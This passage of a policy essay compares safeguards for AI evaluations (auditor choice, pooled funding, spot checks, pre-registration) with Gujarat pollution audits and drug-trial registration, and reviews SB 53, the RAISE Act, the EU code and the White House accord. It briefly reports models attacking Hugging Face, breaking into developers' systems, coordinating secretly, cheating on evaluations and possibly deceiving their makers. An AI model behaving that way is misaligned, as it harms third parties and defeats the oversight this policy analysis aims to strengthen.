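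The new package made auditors 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind, which would leave about 6% of readings false. The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at the factories with the new package, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This comparison comes much closer than anything in AI to isolating the effect of incentives.

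Gujarat already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. Auditors still filed false reports, partly because the regulator thought the audits were useless and barely read them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Spot checks do little if factories can still choose their auditor, because auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Without spot checks, raising the fee has little effect because the factory can pay the auditor on the side.

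The reform was easier in Gujarat than it would be in AI for two reasons. A second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later, whereas nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. Factories also knew that the regulator often punished violations, so a truthful report gave them a reason to clean up.

### Declaring drug trials in advance

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues published *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They compared the published results with a full list of the tests, which readers of system cards can't do. Drug companies had registered 74 studies of 12 antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which made its own judgement of each.

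The FDA considered 38 of the studies positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared as if they were positive, and three appeared as negative. A doctor reading the journals saw 48 positive results in 51 studies (94%), while the FDA considered 38 of all 74 positive (51%). Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them.

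The FDA's list exposed the selection but didn't prevent it, because doctors weren't reading the FDA's files. Public registration is supposed to prevent such selection by making researchers state their main outcome before they know the results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined its effect in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, using 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome (57%), compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

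Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Because the government funded the trials, they are also better evidence of researchers' preference for positive results than of how companies behave when they have something to sell.

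AI testers would need a looser form of registration, because they often find a danger by following up an odd result. They could declare the planned tests in advance and label any later ones as unplanned. If a company worries that publishing the plan would help attackers or make it easy to train a model to pass, it could deposit the plan with a regulator and release it with the results. Registration would be harder to enforce than in medicine. Major medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but a company publishes its system card on its own website.

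### Five levers and what each can fix

These cases suggest that a rule for AI evaluations could change five things: when the report is published, how the auditor is chosen, who provides the money, how the auditor is checked, and how freely tests can be picked afterwards.

Fixing the date stops a company from holding back a report until it suits, but it doesn't make the report honest. Every audit in Gujarat was due by 15 February, under both arrangements. In the first year, about 28% of the factories submitted nothing, although the regulator could cut off their electricity for it. (Some had closed, or disputed that the rule covered them.)

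Preventing companies from choosing their auditor removes the auditor's reward for leniency, but only if several auditors can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Very few organisations can assess whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment inside a company, and if only one can, random assignment makes no difference. In that case, whether the company can refuse that evaluator access matters more.

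A common fund protects evaluators' income when they write harsh reports. It would help more with commercial auditors than with METR, which already takes no money from AI companies.

Checking the checker can work even if the second team repeats only a few of the tests. Suppose an evaluator shades five results in a report and another team repeats a random 20% of the evaluator's tests. The chance that the second team repeats at least one of the five is about

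1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Repeating a test can catch a false measurement, but it can't show whether the evaluator chose an interpretation because it was convenient. For example, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. Evaluators can avoid suspicion about such choices by declaring their scoring rules before they see any results.

### What the current rules require

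California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the report "before or at the time of" deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A system card that contains the required information is enough.

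Neither New York nor California requires an outside audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill originally required one, and that California's working group had recommended third-party audits to help "align commercial incentives with public welfare". Instead, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical.

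The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send a full report to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, and publish a shorter version if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page promise that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It asks each of them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

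| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | State law, with civil penalties | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Voluntary |
| When the report is due | Before or at deployment | To the regulator by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the regulator agrees and gets an interim report | No date for the auditor's findings |
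| Who picks the evaluator | The company, if it uses one | The company, which must appoint a qualified independent one, with exceptions | The company |
| Common fund | No | No | No |
| Who checks the evaluator | Nobody | The AI Office can sometimes test a model itself | Nobody outside the company |
| What companies declare in advance | A safety framework | A safety framework | A roadmap for safety controls |
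| What they may leave out | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | From the public version, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | No public report required |

The state laws mainly affect publication dates. If they had applied in 2025, they would have prohibited Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's 42-day delay with Grok 4, assuming the models were large enough for the laws to cover.

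SB 53 also makes it harder for Google to use its old excuse that a release was experimental. The law's definition of deployment excludes access that a company gives outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to describe a public beta that way, but it would struggle to if it had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. It is less clear whether a version like GPT-5.4 Pro, which is probably an existing model given extra attempts, counts as "substantially modified".

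When the law requires a report by launch, the company still chooses the launch date. A company in a hurry can therefore meet the deadline without allowing enough time for testing.

SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with reported revenue of more than $40 billion a year, takes in that much in about 13 minutes. In Dye's theory, a penalty that small would barely change what a large company hides. The embarrassment of being found to have broken the law probably matters more, but a violation can be hard to establish when the company wrote the framework itself, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

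According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, companies must also publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and give a reason. This makes it harder to lower a standard quietly, but it is much weaker than trial registration. A framework describes a company's general approach, so the company can still decide later which tests to run and which scores to emphasise.

### Who gets to see the redacted parts

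In California, a company that redacts a published document must explain the redaction and keep the original. Requiring an explanation prevents the kind of silent removal that METR accepted in its Frontier Risk Report. But companies can redact trade secrets, which can include most of what an outsider would need to check a claim about how much AI is speeding up a company's research.

Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so it can read company secrets that are kept from the public. The public version is only a summary, and the code sets no separate deadline for it, so ordinary readers may learn less than they would in California. An EU official could read something like Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, while the public saw only the more reassuring wording.

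California also has a confidential channel, for models that a company uses internally. According to PolicyRisk, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks of internal use every three months, or on another written schedule. This is the only reporting date in SB 53 that doesn't depend on a launch or an accident, and it partly addresses METR's complaint that risk begins before release. The summaries will be useful only if the office reads them more carefully than Gujarat's regulator read its audits.

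### The auditors due by 31 December

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish its work.

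This order is awkward because the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it will presumably check against. An experienced auditor could improve the standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be judging partly its own work.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) pointed out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of auditors' work.

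The Gujarat case suggests that the last of these matters most. Auditors there were qualified but still filed false reports. They became much more truthful when someone other than the company being audited assigned them, paid them and checked their readings. Under the accord, the company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

US financial auditing is a middle way. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Duflo and colleagues note that since 2002 a separate nonprofit body has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and set fines. A similar body for AI could inspect a sample of auditors' files without assigning every audit. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt that rule.

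The accord has one advantage over the state laws because it gets outsiders into all six companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the auditor's findings go to an independent committee of the board. Directors with a duty to shareholders may act on a private warning that they would have fought to keep out of a public report. But if nobody publishes the findings, customers and governments can't use them to compare how dangerous the companies are, even though the audits can make each company safer.

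A bill in the New York State Senate would require a large developer to engage a third-party verifier every year to report on, among other things, whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could not choose an affiliate but would otherwise still select the verifier, so the bill would set the timing of the review while keeping the central weakness of the issuer-pays model.

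### Accidents that the law didn't cover

SB 53 has separate deadlines for reporting accidents. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the deadline is 15 days for loss of control or unauthorised access that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of these rules applied when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to watch for models that might get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's private data.

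That definition clearly fits the attack on Hugging Face. It may not cover cases where models break into their own developer's systems or coordinate secretly on a public website, though these could be early signs of a worse accident. OpenAI would also be asking the state to require monitoring that the company was already building, so the requirement would burden it less than a competitor starting from nothing.

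Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" around established companies but might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned California a year earlier that start-ups often couldn't afford to comply with rules meant for large companies.

### Proposals for stronger rules

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

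The waiting period is the most interesting part for the timing of evaluations because it starts from internal use instead of sale. Sixty to 90 days is roughly 43 to 64 working days, compared with the 10 METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. If evaluators got access at the start, they could write new tests and repeat failed ones, and the company could not launch sooner by hurrying them. But someone would have to decide which models count as "much stronger", and a company deciding this for itself would have a strong reason to call an improvement modest.

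Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Anthropic would find it easier than a small rival to house a team of evaluators. But a leading company loses more from a compulsory wait, which applies only to companies with a much stronger model to hold back.

Senator Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes further on the choice of auditor. In the September letter to OpenAI, his office presented the bill as a way to get "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing". The version he and Senator Josh Hawley first introduced in 2025 would have created a testing programme in the US Department of Energy, barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part, and set penalties of at least $1 million a day. At that rate,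 a 42-day delay like xAI's would cost at least $42 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

A government tester doesn't need to please a company that can't refuse its tests. But the 2025 bill called for classified testing, so the public might learn little about the results. The government can also have its own reasons to present a model as safe or dangerous, particularly if it's a customer. Publishing at least the verdict and date of each test would reduce this problem without revealing how to carry out an attack.

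Pooled funding would be cheap for the largest companies. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's revenue alone would raise more than $40 million a year, a large sum compared with the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. Deciding who controls the money would be harder. In Gujarat, researchers raised the pool for the experiment, so it is weak evidence of how a fund would work if the companies paying into it could also cut it. Without a right of access, even well-funded evaluators would still need permission.

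Assessments at regular intervals need fewer new arrangements. METR proposes that developers work with it on the same three questions about their internal AI. It would examine past incidents and whether training may be hiding worse misbehaviour, whether the company's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up the company's progress. If every developer answered these questions on a known date, outsiders would notice a missing report, and a company couldn't drop a question because its answer had become embarrassing.

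Regular reports go out of date quickly, though. Anthropic announced new models on 1 September, about three weeks later, and on 9 November 2026, so a yearly report could miss all three. With a report every three months, a model launched at a random time would come out, on average, about six weeks after the last report. A company could also time its launches just after a report to get the longest wait before the next. The sensible answer is to keep a short launch-day report on what has changed and leave the deeper questions to the regular assessment.

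### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company. If a proper outside assessment cost $5 million, that would be about 0.01% of OpenAI's annual revenue but 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. SB 53 addresses this by reserving its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups, but it also exempts a small company from those duties if it builds a dangerous model. A rule based on what the model can do would fit the risk better, though somebody would have to test the model to know whether the rule applies.

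Secrecy is a good reason to limit who reads a report, but a weaker reason to let the company decide alone. Details of how a model finds software flaws could help criminals, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Evaluators can avoid some of this risk by reading the material at the company, as METR's team does at Anthropic. They then need the right to publish their conclusions and to say what they had to leave out. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether material was removed for security or because it was inconvenient for the company.

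The shortage of evaluators is the hardest of these objections to answer quickly. The EU code already makes an exception for a company that searches for a qualified independent evaluator and can't find one. This is realistic, but it also rewards a half-hearted search. The six companies that signed the accord all need an auditor by the same day, so they are likely to rush and hire people they already know. Regulators could start by assigning evaluators to repeatable tests, such as hacking benchmarks, where several organisations can do the work and a second team can check it. So few people may be qualified to judge whether a model would deceive its makers that rules for choosing between them would not matter much yet.
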